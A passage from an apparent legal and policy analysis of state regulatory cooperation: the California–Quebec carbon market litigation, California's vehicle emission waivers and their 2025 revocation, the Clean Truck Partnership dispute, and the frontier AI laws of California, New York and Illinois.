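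Offsets are another weak point. An offset credit represents a reduction outside the cap, such as extra carbon stored in a landowner's forest. A refinery can use the credit in place of an allowance, but if the forest would have stored that carbon anyway, the refinery's emissions aren't offset. Researchers at the nonprofit CarbonPlan estimated in 2021 that about 29% of the Californian forest credits they analyzed had no real climate benefit, which CARB disputed.

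The market guards against bad offset credits with rules on their quality and quantity. Both agreements require offset reductions to be "real, additional, quantifiable, permanent, verifiable, and enforceable", and California limits how much of its obligation a company can meet with credits. The limit reduces the damage from bad credits but doesn't improve their quality. Washington State also removes one allowance from its budget for every offset credit a company uses, so a worthless credit doesn't raise the total that companies may emit. California's 2025 extension law introduces the same safeguard, and another 2025 law requires CARB to update its rules for offset projects.

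Industry's main objection is leakage, since manufacturers that pay for their emissions in California compete with manufacturers elsewhere that pay nothing. KQED reported that Valero planned to shut its refinery in Benicia, California, by April 2026, citing high costs and strict environmental rules. Carbon allowances are only one of those costs, so the closure does not show how much leakage the market causes.

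California, Quebec and Washington respond by giving manufacturers free allowances. This protects factories that compete with unregulated rivals, but it reduces auction revenue, which was the critics' complaint about the May changes. The Department of Ecology expects the link to make leakage less likely in Washington by lowering costs there, though it could not estimate by how much. Electricity needs a different solution because a utility can buy power from another state. California therefore requires importers to hand in allowances for the emissions of the out-of-state plants that generated the power.

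## The court test of California's agreement with Quebec

On October 23, 2019, the federal government sued to end the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's. It filed the case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California against the state, Governor Gavin Newsom, CARB and WCI, Inc. In its complaint, as quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*, the government called it "anathema to our system of government" for states to conduct their own foreign policy. Government lawyers later tried to widen the case to all of California's 2006 climate law, but Judge William Shubb confined it to the agreement with Quebec, the state's contract with WCI, Inc. and the provisions of state law that allow linkage.

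The government argued that the agreement was a treaty, which no state may make, or at least a compact, which needs the consent of Congress. It also argued that the link intruded on foreign relations and foreign commerce. Shubb rejected the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 and the foreign-relations claim that July, by which time the government had withdrawn the commerce claim. There was no trial because the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts.

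### The ban on state treaties

Article I of the Constitution provides that "No State shall enter into any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". The ban has no exceptions, so not even Congress can authorize a state treaty. But the Constitution does not define a treaty, and only a handful of Supreme Court cases have considered what counts as one, as Shubb noted in his March ruling in *United States of America v. State of California* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020).

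Shubb relied mainly on *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a state boundary. In that case, the Supreme Court described the treaties that states may not make as agreements "of a political character", such as military alliances, arrangements for mutual government, transfers of sovereignty and general commercial privileges. The federal government argued that the Quebec agreement fitted this description because it was binding and merged the laws of the two jurisdictions in an important area of commerce. Shubb disagreed because California and Quebec had each adopted their own targets and rules, and either program could run without the other. He also found that accepting each other's permits was a much narrower privilege than those in a real commercial treaty, such as the 1778 treaty between the United States and France, which covered trade and shipping in general and granted free ports.

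The federal government's most quotable authority was a sentence from *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court said that a state "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India". Shubb wrote that he was "at a loss to understand" what the justices had meant, since that case was about whether Massachusetts could sue a federal agency and did not involve a proposed treaty. He treated the sentence as a passing comment, but the Supreme Court might give it more weight if it heard an appeal.

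### The Compact Clause

Another clause of Article I requires a state to get the consent of Congress before it enters into "any Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power". The Supreme Court has not read this literally, so Congress does not have to vote on every memorandum a governor signs. In *Virginia v. Tennessee*, the Court limited the clause to agreements that increase the political power of the states in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy.

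Shubb used *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) to decide whether the Quebec agreement was a compact. In that case, New England states had passed laws that let banks from elsewhere in the region buy local ones, and companies argued that these laws amounted to an unapproved compact. The Supreme Court looked for four signs of a compact: a joint body that regulates, rules that take effect only if the other party acts too, a limit to one region, and a ban on changing or ending the arrangement alone.

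Shubb found none of them in the Quebec agreement. WCI, Inc. was a joint body that ran auctions and kept records, but it had no power to make or enforce rules. The agreement did not require either government to pass anything, and partners from any part of the world could join. Leaving was a less straightforward question, because the parties could terminate the agreement only by unanimous written consent. Shubb gave more weight to California's freedom to repeal its own regulations, and pointed to Ontario, which had simply left. The federal government replied that too much money was now at stake for California to do the same. By then the state had raised about $12 billion from 21 joint auctions. Shubb held that the cost of leaving was irrelevant as long as the state was legally free to go.

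Even an agreement with all four signs needs Congress's consent only if it increases the states' power at the federal government's expense. To apply this test, Shubb turned to *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Several states had set up a commission, without Congress's consent, that could audit the taxes of companies operating across state lines. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement after asking whether it let a state do anything it could not do alone, whether the states had handed sovereign power to an outside body, and whether each could withdraw at any time. California could already limit air pollution within its borders, so in Shubb's view the link with Quebec gave the state no new power.

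The Supreme Court developed these tests for agreements between states, and both sides acknowledged that it has never explicitly applied them to an agreement with a foreign power. Shubb applied them because other courts had done so, in cases about a drainage agreement between North Dakota and Manitoba and a program for returning unaccompanied minors to Mexico. A 2001 State Department memorandum had also predicted that the Supreme Court would use the same test.

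The government also pointed out that in the Clean Air Act, Congress consented to pollution agreements between states but did not mention foreign partners, and it inferred that Congress had meant to exclude them. Shubb replied that consent matters only for agreements that need it, and that withholding consent in advance is different from banning an agreement.

### Foreign-affairs preemption

California came closer to losing in July, when Shubb considered two kinds of preemption in his second ruling, also titled *United States of America v. State of California* (2020). Under conflict preemption, a state law can be invalid because it conflicts with an express foreign policy of the national government. Under field preemption, it can be invalid even without such a policy if the state has intruded on foreign affairs and has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility.

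States lost both of the Supreme Court's main cases on conflict with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months after the ban took effect, Congress passed milder sanctions and let the president decide when to lift them. The Court struck down the state law because it deprived the president of bargaining power that Congress had given him.

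*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to AI because it concerned a disclosure law. California had ordered insurers to publish details of policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. The president had negotiated agreements with European governments that favored voluntary settlements. California's law used compulsion instead, and the Supreme Court struck it down.

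In the Quebec case, the federal government could not point to any comparable agreement. It cited a 1987 climate act, which set only general goals and required a report to Congress, and the 1992 UN climate convention, which shared the California market's aim of cutting emissions cheaply. It also cited President Trump's announcement that he would leave the Paris Agreement and negotiate a better deal, but Shubb held that a plan to negotiate is not yet a policy that a state can contradict. California won in 2020 after losing in *Garamendi* largely because Trump had only announced that he wanted a climate agreement, whereas a president had already signed agreements on Holocaust claims before *Garamendi*.

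The government also argued that Californian permits could help Canada meet its Paris target and so undercut the American withdrawal. Shubb found that only countries in the Paris Agreement can authorize such transfers. California and Quebec were not parties to it, and the United States was about to leave.

Field preemption goes back to *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law restricting inheritance by people living abroad, even though no treaty barred the law. State judges had begun judging foreign governments, and the Court saw a "great potential for disruption". In the federal courts of the western states, a challenger must now prove that the state has both gone beyond its traditional responsibilities and intruded on the federal power over foreign affairs.

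Shubb ruled that creating an international carbon market fell outside the state's traditional responsibilities, although limiting emissions at home fell within them. The legislature had weakened California's position by writing in the 2006 law that it hoped to encourage "other countries to act". He compared the program to two California laws that a federal appeals court had struck down, one about art looted in the Holocaust and the other about insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. In a footnote, he said that a purely domestic market would probably be within the state's power.

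California won because the federal government could not prove that the agreement intruded on its foreign policy. In *Crosby*, allies had protested to the federal government, Japan and the European Union had brought complaints to the World Trade Organization, and American officials had consistently reported that the Massachusetts law was hampering their diplomacy. The government had no such evidence about California's carbon market, and as recently as 2014 it had called the market complementary to federal policy. Shubb considered it "a distinct possibility" that other countries would bargain with California instead of the federal government, but he would not strike down a program over something that might never happen. An administration that could show formal complaints from trading partners, or a negotiation that California had damaged, would have a much stronger case.

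### The claim about foreign commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade with foreign nations. Courts have inferred that this power also limits state laws that burden such trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is known as the dormant foreign Commerce Clause. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down local taxes on Japanese shipping containers because Japan already taxed them in full and the Court wanted the United States to speak with one voice on foreign trade.

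According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*, the carbon market has neither defect, because it creates no risk of multiple taxation and is consistent with U.S. treaties. No court has decided whether that is right. In April 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) asked to drop the claim, calling it "largely duplicative" of the foreign affairs claim. California did not object, and Shubb dismissed it. His rulings therefore do not settle whether a state may accept permits or audits from one country while refusing them from another.

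### How the appeal ended

The Trump administration appealed in September 2020, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal, as Mindock (2021) reported in *Biden Admin. Drops Challenge To Calif.'s Cap-And-Trade Deal*. Both sides agreed to the dismissal, which a mediator signed on April 22, 2021, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. State of California* (2021), so no higher court reviewed Shubb's reasoning.

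A district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even Shubb's colleagues in Sacramento, though they can adopt its reasoning if it persuades them. A lawyer writing on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, agreed with both rulings but "wouldn't bet that the Supreme Court will agree". The lawyer thought the July ruling was stronger than the March one. That is debatable, since in July California lost half of the test for field preemption and won because evidence was missing.

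### How strictly to read the clause

Defenders of such agreements rely heavily on existing practice. In *Foreign Affairs Federalism* (2016), a book that Shubb cited in the July ruling, the legal scholars Michael Glennon and Robert Sloane counted more than 400 agreements between American states and Canadian provinces. Thirteen professors of foreign relations law, 13 former diplomats and officials, and a group of 14 states filed briefs supporting California. The Harvard program warned that if the Supreme Court struck down the Quebec agreement, hundreds of others could become suspect. It also said that most experts expect the test for agreements between states to apply to agreements with foreign partners.

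The Constitution's wording supports the strict reading, since "any Agreement" is hard to read as "some agreements". *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), one of the few Supreme Court cases about a state's dealings with a foreign government, also gives it some support. Vermont's governor had ordered the arrest and handover of a man wanted for murder in Quebec. Chief Justice Roger Taney thought even an informal understanding between the two governments could count as an agreement, but he wrote for only some of the justices, so his opinion is not binding.

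The Justice Department took a similarly strict line in 2020, arguing that California had no right to "an independent foreign policy" on emissions, according to Legal Planet's *Trump Administration's Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020). In its *Reply in Support of its Second Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020), the department said the agreement clearly conflicted with American foreign policy. It worried that, in practice, foreign governments would bypass Washington and deal with individual states.

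The two readings differ mainly over who has to act first. Under the strict reading, a state needs Congress's approval before its agreement can take effect, so Congress can block the agreement by doing nothing. Under Shubb's reading, the agreement stands until someone proves that it encroaches on federal power. Long practice favors his view, but it is weaker evidence for AI agreements, because the federal government would have more reason to object to an agreement about the most capable AI models than it had to object to hundreds about matters such as drainage.

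### Federal action since 2025

President Trump returned to the subject on April 8, 2025, with an executive order, *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he accuses California of "adopting impossible caps" on carbon and forcing businesses to pay large sums for credits. He instructs the attorney general to identify state laws that burden domestic energy and may be illegal, giving priority to those on climate change and greenhouse gases. She must then act to stop enforcement of any she finds illegal. The order does not itself cancel any state law. Maggie Coulter, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the president's quarrel with California was probably part of the reason the order mentioned cap-and-trade.

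By May 2026, the Justice Department had gone on to sue Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota over their climate cases against oil companies, and New York and Vermont over laws that charge energy producers for climate damage (Clark, 2026, *The Trump admin is trying to stop state climate lawsuits*). Federal judges dismissed the Hawaii and Michigan suits because the government had not shown a concrete injury. None of the suits Clark described challenged the carbon market.

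New York then lost twice in court over a law that would have made fossil fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change, based on past emissions anywhere in the world. A federal court in northern New York held that charging foreign producers for foreign emissions would intrude on foreign affairs, according to Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*. On September 23, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan ruled for the federal government and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. He relied on the Clean Air Act and the foreign-affairs power, according to Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*.

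New York had not signed anything with a foreign government. It lost on foreign-affairs grounds because its law reached emissions abroad. California's market mainly charges companies for emissions in the state, so the New York rulings don't show that the Quebec link is unlawful. But judges have accepted a foreign-affairs argument against a state climate law, and a state that penalizes an AI developer for what it does in another country could lose on the same grounds.

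Some of the basis for the 2020 rulings has also changed. Shubb found California's market consistent with the 1992 climate convention, but the United States has since decided to withdraw from it, as noted in a brief by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) in the New York litigation. Withdrawal removes an argument for California but does not create a federal policy that its market contradicts. The 2025 order is more useful to the federal government because it states a policy on carbon caps that did not exist in 2019. But the order deals mostly with domestic energy, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as foreign policy. The Supreme Court may change the law further in a case brought by Boulder, Colorado. Oil companies have asked it to rule that federal law bars local governments from suing over global emissions, and Clark expected no decision before 2027.

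Washington State's plan to join the market gives the federal government a new agreement to challenge in court. Governor Bob Ferguson presented the plan as a counterweight to President Trump, according to *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets* (von Kaenel, 2026). In 2020, the federal government quoted similar remarks by California's governors to argue that the state was conducting foreign policy. Judge Shubb dismissed them as "typical political hyperbole", but another judge could treat such remarks as evidence of the program's real purpose.

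### Three possible AI agreements

If California negotiated with a foreign country that has its own AI safety agency, the state would start from a slightly weaker legal position than it had with Quebec, because Shubb counted Quebec's status as a province in California's favor.

A memorandum to share incident reports would probably survive a court challenge. California would share the safety incident reports that developers file under SB 53, and its partner would send its own reports in return. Either side could stop at any time. The memorandum would create no regulator and give California no new power over developers. The Quebec agreement also provided for exchanges of confidential information, and Judge Shubb still ruled that it was not a compact. A foreign-affairs challenge would need evidence of real harm to diplomacy, and it is hard to imagine how sharing reports about malfunctioning models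 would cause any.

It is easier to imagine a legal problem with the contents of the reports California shares. A report might explain how a model helped someone design a weapon, and federal secrecy or export law could forbid the state to send that information abroad. The memorandum should therefore let California withhold such material. State law may also need to change before officials can give companies' confidential reports to a foreign agency.

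**Mutual recognition of safety audits** is legally doubtful. California would accept reports from auditors the partner certifies, and the partner would accept reports from the verifiers California plans to certify under SB 813. This is the closest equivalent to the carbon market and could pass the Compact Clause test for the same reasons, but California would have to write the recognition into its own rules and keep the power to reject a bad audit or end the arrangement. If it had to accept whatever the foreign agency approved, opponents could argue that it had given up sovereign power.

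Foreign-affairs preemption is the greater danger. A judge who followed Shubb would probably find that an international system of AI audits goes beyond a state's traditional responsibilities, as Shubb found that an international carbon market did. California's case would then depend on whether the federal government could prove an intrusion on its power over foreign affairs. The government lacked that kind of evidence in 2020, but it would have some if a country stopped negotiating an audit agreement with Washington because it already had access to California. A country whose auditors California refused to recognize might also complain of discrimination, which would raise the question about foreign commerce that the Quebec case left open. California could reduce that risk by offering to recognize the auditors of any country that met published standards.

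A declared federal foreign policy on AI could defeat both agreements. If the president signed an agreement under which developers reported incidents only to national agencies, California's memorandum would conflict with it, much as the state's insurance law conflicted with federal policy in *Garamendi*. On Shubb's reasoning, a speech or an announced plan to negotiate would not be enough. An executive order against state AI agreements with foreign governments would be a harder case. The July ruling lists "express executive branch policy" as something that can displace state law, but notes that the president's authority is less certain where Congress has not acted.

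**A joint cap on training runs** that neither side may lift alone would probably be struck down. Suppose California and its partner agreed that no developer in either place could train a model with more than 10^27 operations until both governments consented. California would have given up the freedom to change its own rule, which was central to its victory in the Quebec case. The cap would also depend on action by both governments, and if they created a joint body to grant exceptions, that body would have real regulatory power. Congress would almost certainly have to consent. The federal government could also argue that limiting how powerful AI may become affects national defense, which would make it much easier to show an intrusion on foreign affairs than it was for carbon permits.

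California could keep most of the cap by giving up the lock. Each government would pass its own limit, announce that it hoped the other would keep to the same number, and remain free to repeal its own limit. That would probably satisfy the Compact Clause, though the foreign-affairs objection would remain. But a partner that wants the lock is worried that California will give in when a developer threatens to leave, and California could still do that if it were free to repeal the cap. If the two governments insisted on the lock, whether the agreement survived would depend on whether a court classified it as a compact or a treaty. Congress can consent to a compact, which turns it into federal law, but it cannot approve a treaty made by a state.

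## California's car emission rules and the states that copied them

California's vehicle emission rules reach much further than its carbon market. By 2025, the states that followed them accounted for about two in five new cars registered in the United States. Judge Shubb found that California could link its carbon market with Quebec's without asking Congress, but the state needs federal permission to set vehicle standards, and Congress revoked part of that permission in June 2025.

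### The waiver and section 177

California began controlling vehicle pollution statewide in 1957, about ten years before the federal government. Other states became more active after 1965, and manufacturers feared having to meet a different standard in each. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but let California seek exemptions. A senator from California told Congress that his state would act as a "testing agent" for the country, according to Judge Beryl Howell's September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

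To use the exemption, California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which lifts the federal ban for those standards. The agency must hold a public hearing and can refuse only if California's determination was arbitrary, the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or manufacturers could not feasibly comply. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one.

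In 1977, Congress added section 177 to the Clean Air Act, which lets other states adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. A state's standards must be identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and manufacturers must get two years' notice. A state can therefore choose California's rules or the federal ones but can't write a third set. Manufacturers had feared 51 standards and wanted one, but had to build either "federal cars" or "California cars", in the words of an appeals court quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025).

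States that copied California's car emission rules are an example of parallel legislation, but here a federal law requires the copies to be identical. These states signed no agreement with California and can return to the federal standards.

As of May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to a congressional research report that Howell cites. CARB estimated that states following the standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations for cars and other light vehicles and 25.4% for heavy vehicles. Dow (2026), in *Vehicle emissions fight score update*, counts 16 adopting states. Fewer states adopted the most demanding rule, which would require all new cars to be zero-emission by 2035. Cota (2024), in *California and States with EV Sales Requirements*, a memo for Vermont legislators, counted 11 states plus California, together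 making up about 30% of the national market.

CARB checks compliance before a vehicle goes on sale. A manufacturer must show that the emission controls meet the standard and will last for the vehicle's useful life, and it needs a new certificate for every model year. For 2025, CARB charged $121,265 to process an application for one family of larger diesel-type engines. The penalty for selling vehicles in California without a certificate can reach $48,788 per vehicle.

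### Why manufacturers built to the stricter rule

The "California effect" is political scientists' name for the tendency of a large state's strict rules to become national ones. It happens when a company would rather sell one product everywhere than make a second version for states with looser rules.

Suppose cleaner equipment adds $100 to the cost of each car, and designing, testing and producing a separate version without it would cost $200 million. A company that sells a million cars in states with the looser rule would save $100 million by leaving the equipment out, which is less than the separate version would cost, so it is better off putting the equipment in every car. If the equipment cost $500 per car, the company would save $500 million and would probably build two versions.

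As more states adopt the strict rule, a company loses more customers by refusing to comply. Making a second version for the remaining states also costs more per car, because the company sells fewer cars there. California's market is large on its own, but section 177 made the market under the state's rules much larger.

The company must also be unable to escape the rule by moving. California's standards apply to the sale and registration of a vehicle, wherever it was built. A carmaker can avoid them only by giving up its customers in California and the adopting states. This protects the rule against the kind of leakage that worries manufacturers in the carbon market.

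Whether a second version is too expensive depends on the product and the rule. The truck manufacturer International told the court that if a judge stopped CARB from enforcing its standards, the company could immediately start changing its California applications to match federal requirements and suspend costly tests. That suggests two versions were practical for at least some trucks. A sales quota also affects the national market less than a limit on exhaust emissions does. California's Advanced Clean Trucks rule required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks or buy credits from companies that had sold more than their share, so a company could comply by selling electric trucks in California and still sell diesel ones in Texas.

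California also influenced the national market because the federal government copied its rules. The first federal emission standards came largely from California. In 1988 the state began requiring new cars to have devices that detect faults in their emission controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. Dow reports that vehicle pollutants in the Los Angeles basin have fallen by 98% over half a century. California's rules surely contributed, but the figure does not separate their effect from the effect of federal standards, many of which followed California's lead.

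### The carmakers' agreements of 2019 and 2020

In September 2019, the first Trump administration withdrew the parts of a 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission cars. California responded by signing contracts with BMW, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo, each of which agreed to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of its new cars by about 3.7% a year through the 2026 model year. The contracts covered cars sold anywhere in the country, which California could not have done through its own regulations.

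The Justice Department opened an inquiry in 2019 into whether the first four companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing on emission limits together. It closed the inquiry in early 2020 without bringing a case. Similar contracts still carry antitrust risk, because competitors that jointly promise a regulator to restrict what they sell may look like a cartel.

It is hard to tell how much the contracts changed what the carmakers did. Howell quotes an appeals court's finding that the carmakers would keep meeting California's low- and zero-emission standards because they had already invested in new models and demand for electric cars was growing. Companies in that position give up little by signing. The EPA also restored the waiver in March 2022, so the contracts had to stand in for the regulation for only two and a half years.

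### What the truck makers signed

California used a contract again in July 2023, this time while it still had federal support. Truck manufacturers had objected that new limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were too strict and came too soon. Their trade association had sued CARB in 2022 over the lack of notice. To avoid years of litigation, CARB negotiated for nine months and signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the association and most of the large manufacturers, including Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo Group.

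CARB agreed to change its rules in ways the industry wanted. The association's president said the deal gave manufacturers more time and "a single nationwide nitrogen oxide emissions standard". In return, the companies promised to meet the listed California rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers" or CARB's authority to make the rules. They also promised not to challenge the rules or waivers in court or support anyone else who did.

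One of the listed rules required every new medium or heavy vehicle sold in California to be zero-emission from the 2036 model year. CARB applied for a waiver for this rule in November 2023 but had not received one when it withdrew the application in January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office.

The partnership covered nearly all of the market for the heaviest trucks. The four manufacturers named above made 99.9% of US retail sales in that class in 2024, according to Transport Topics. Several engine makers and electric-truck makers such as Tesla did not join. The contract had no penalty clause and did not set out what would happen if a signatory broke its promises.

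### How Congress revoked three waivers

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel new federal agency rules. The Senate can do this by a simple majority, whereas most legislation needs 60 votes, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) explains. The act applies only to rules, but the EPA had always classified its waivers as orders, which decide one applicant's case. The EPA also wrote in the waivers that the act did not apply.

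In February 2025, the EPA nevertheless began sending Congress three waivers as rules. They covered Advanced Clean Trucks, the limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks, and Advanced Clean Cars II, which contained the 2035 requirement for cars. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, concluded in March that the waivers were not rules. The Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, agreed.

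The House voted to cancel the waivers anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian, so Senate leaders had the chamber adopt a point of order that allowed the fast procedure. The Senate then narrowly passed all three resolutions, and Trump signed them on June 12.

The resolutions also limit what a future president can do. The first Trump administration withdrew a waiver, and the Biden administration restored it. But the Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it, so even an EPA that supported the three waivers could not simply grant them again.

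### The truck contract in court

The federal government next challenged the Clean Truck Partnership. On August 7, 2025, the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International, calling the contract an illegal attempt to enforce rules that federal law had displaced. It told them to "cease and desist" from complying but threatened no particular penalty. Three days later, the three companies and PACCAR told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, that they would decide what to sell without regard to the contract's restrictions.

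The four companies sued CARB on August 11, saying in their complaint that they had been "caught in the crossfire" between California and Washington (Climate Litigation Database, *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*). Two weeks later, CARB told manufacturers that they could sell vehicles in California that met only the federal standards, but it reserved the right to enforce its own rules for those vehicles later if a court found the resolutions invalid.

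On October 27, CARB sued the four companies for breach of contract and asked for an order forcing them to comply. On October 31, Judge Dena Coggins issued a preliminary injunction that barred the state from enforcing the partnership while the case continued. CARB had argued that the companies faced no harm because they had already abandoned the deal, but its lawsuit undercut that argument by creating a concrete threat of enforcement. Coggins also pointed to the 2036 requirement, for which CARB had never obtained a waiver. The state was therefore using a contract to enforce a standard that it could not enforce as a regulation.

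Coggins found only "serious questions" about whether the partnership was lawful, which is a lower standard than a final decision requires. She refused to block California's underlying rules because CARB was not enforcing them at the time. She also refused to block an executive order in which Governor Newsom told agencies to favor compliant manufacturers in state purchasing and funding.

The companies and the federal government asked for final judgment in April 2026, and California asked for judgment in its favor in June. California argues that the resolutions were unlawful and the truck rules should still take effect (Law360, *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*). The Climate Litigation Database lists no final ruling, and its latest entry is California's June filing. The partnership also faces a lawsuit from the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, a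 business group, and the federal government joined that lawsuit in June (Mealey's, *California Federal Judge Grants U.S. Intervention In Clean Trucks Suit*, 2026).

A contract is most useful to a state if it still binds companies after the regulation behind it is gone. Federal law may not allow this, because a state could then get around any preemption law by having companies agree to obey the preempted rule. The four truck makers had also accepted the deal when they expected California to have the power to regulate them anyway, and all of them wanted to leave once they no longer expected that.

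### The states' challenge to the revocation

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers as rules, and that Congress violated the Congressional Review Act, the separation of powers and the constitutional rights of states. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* describes the other plaintiffs as states that had adopted at least one of the three California regulations.

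The states' main difficulty is that Congress passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any federal law. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States* sets out the group's view that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the act while making a law. The states reply that the act's fast-track procedure and its ban on review cover only real rules. If an agency could bring any decision under the act by calling it a rule, the limits Congress wrote into the act would mean little.

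At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling on the act, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The appeals court had held that a resolution passed by both houses and signed by the president meets the Constitution's requirements for making a law. But Gilliam also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to Vadum's (2026) *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. In July, an appeals court allowed three trade groups for carmakers and dealers to join the case. In September, Howell described the case as ongoing, and the Climate Litigation Database lists no decision on the states' main claims, so the revocation remains in force.

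California has done better at stopping the EPA before Congress votes. In June 2026, the agency sent Congress four more waivers it had granted between 2009 and 2024, including the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. It sent another two in July. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reported for Reuters that if the administration succeeded, California would be barred indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions.

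On September 2, Howell blocked the EPA's effort to send the four June waivers to Congress. She reasoned that the agency had either changed its long-held view that waivers are not rules, a change that a court can review, or sent Congress a misleading report. Her ruling is a preliminary injunction against an agency and does not restore the three waivers that Congress canceled in 2025. Gilliam must decide the harder question of whether a court can undo what Congress has enacted.

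### A permission that Congress could withdraw

Federal permission gave California's vehicle rules much of their strength. It let other states adopt the rules without negotiating with California. It also protected those states in court, which an agreement between governors could not have done. In 1993, after New York car dealers challenged their state's adoption of the rules, a federal judge held that Congress had accepted the consequences for dealers and buyers when it allowed states to copy California.

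The same permission also made all the adopting states' rules vulnerable to the loss of California's waivers. Each state had adopted the standards through its own process, but section 177 covers only standards for which California has a waiver. When Congress canceled the three waivers, the 1967 ban applied again in every state that had copied those rules. By contrast, Ontario could leave the carbon market without affecting the legal force of California's or Quebec's regulations.

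Congress displaced California's car emission rules by removing an exception to an existing preemption law, and it found a way to do so without 60 votes in the Senate. State laws on frontier AI do not depend on a federal waiver, so Congress could not displace them the same way.

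## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have nearly matching laws on frontier AI, although nothing required them to match. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and three months later signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which repeats most of California's text and adds a yearly outside audit.

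### What the laws require

All three laws rely mainly on publication. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, according to the text archived by AGORA. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

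Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. In California, the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, while in Illinois the state agency has a role in setting the schedule.

New York and California require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The laws differ more in deadlines, audits and supervision.

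| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Must publish | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
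| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
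| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will probably become the working standard for all three states. New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, as the extract in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. A company that has to tell New York about an incident within three days gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

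The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. In California and Illinois, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may require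 the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

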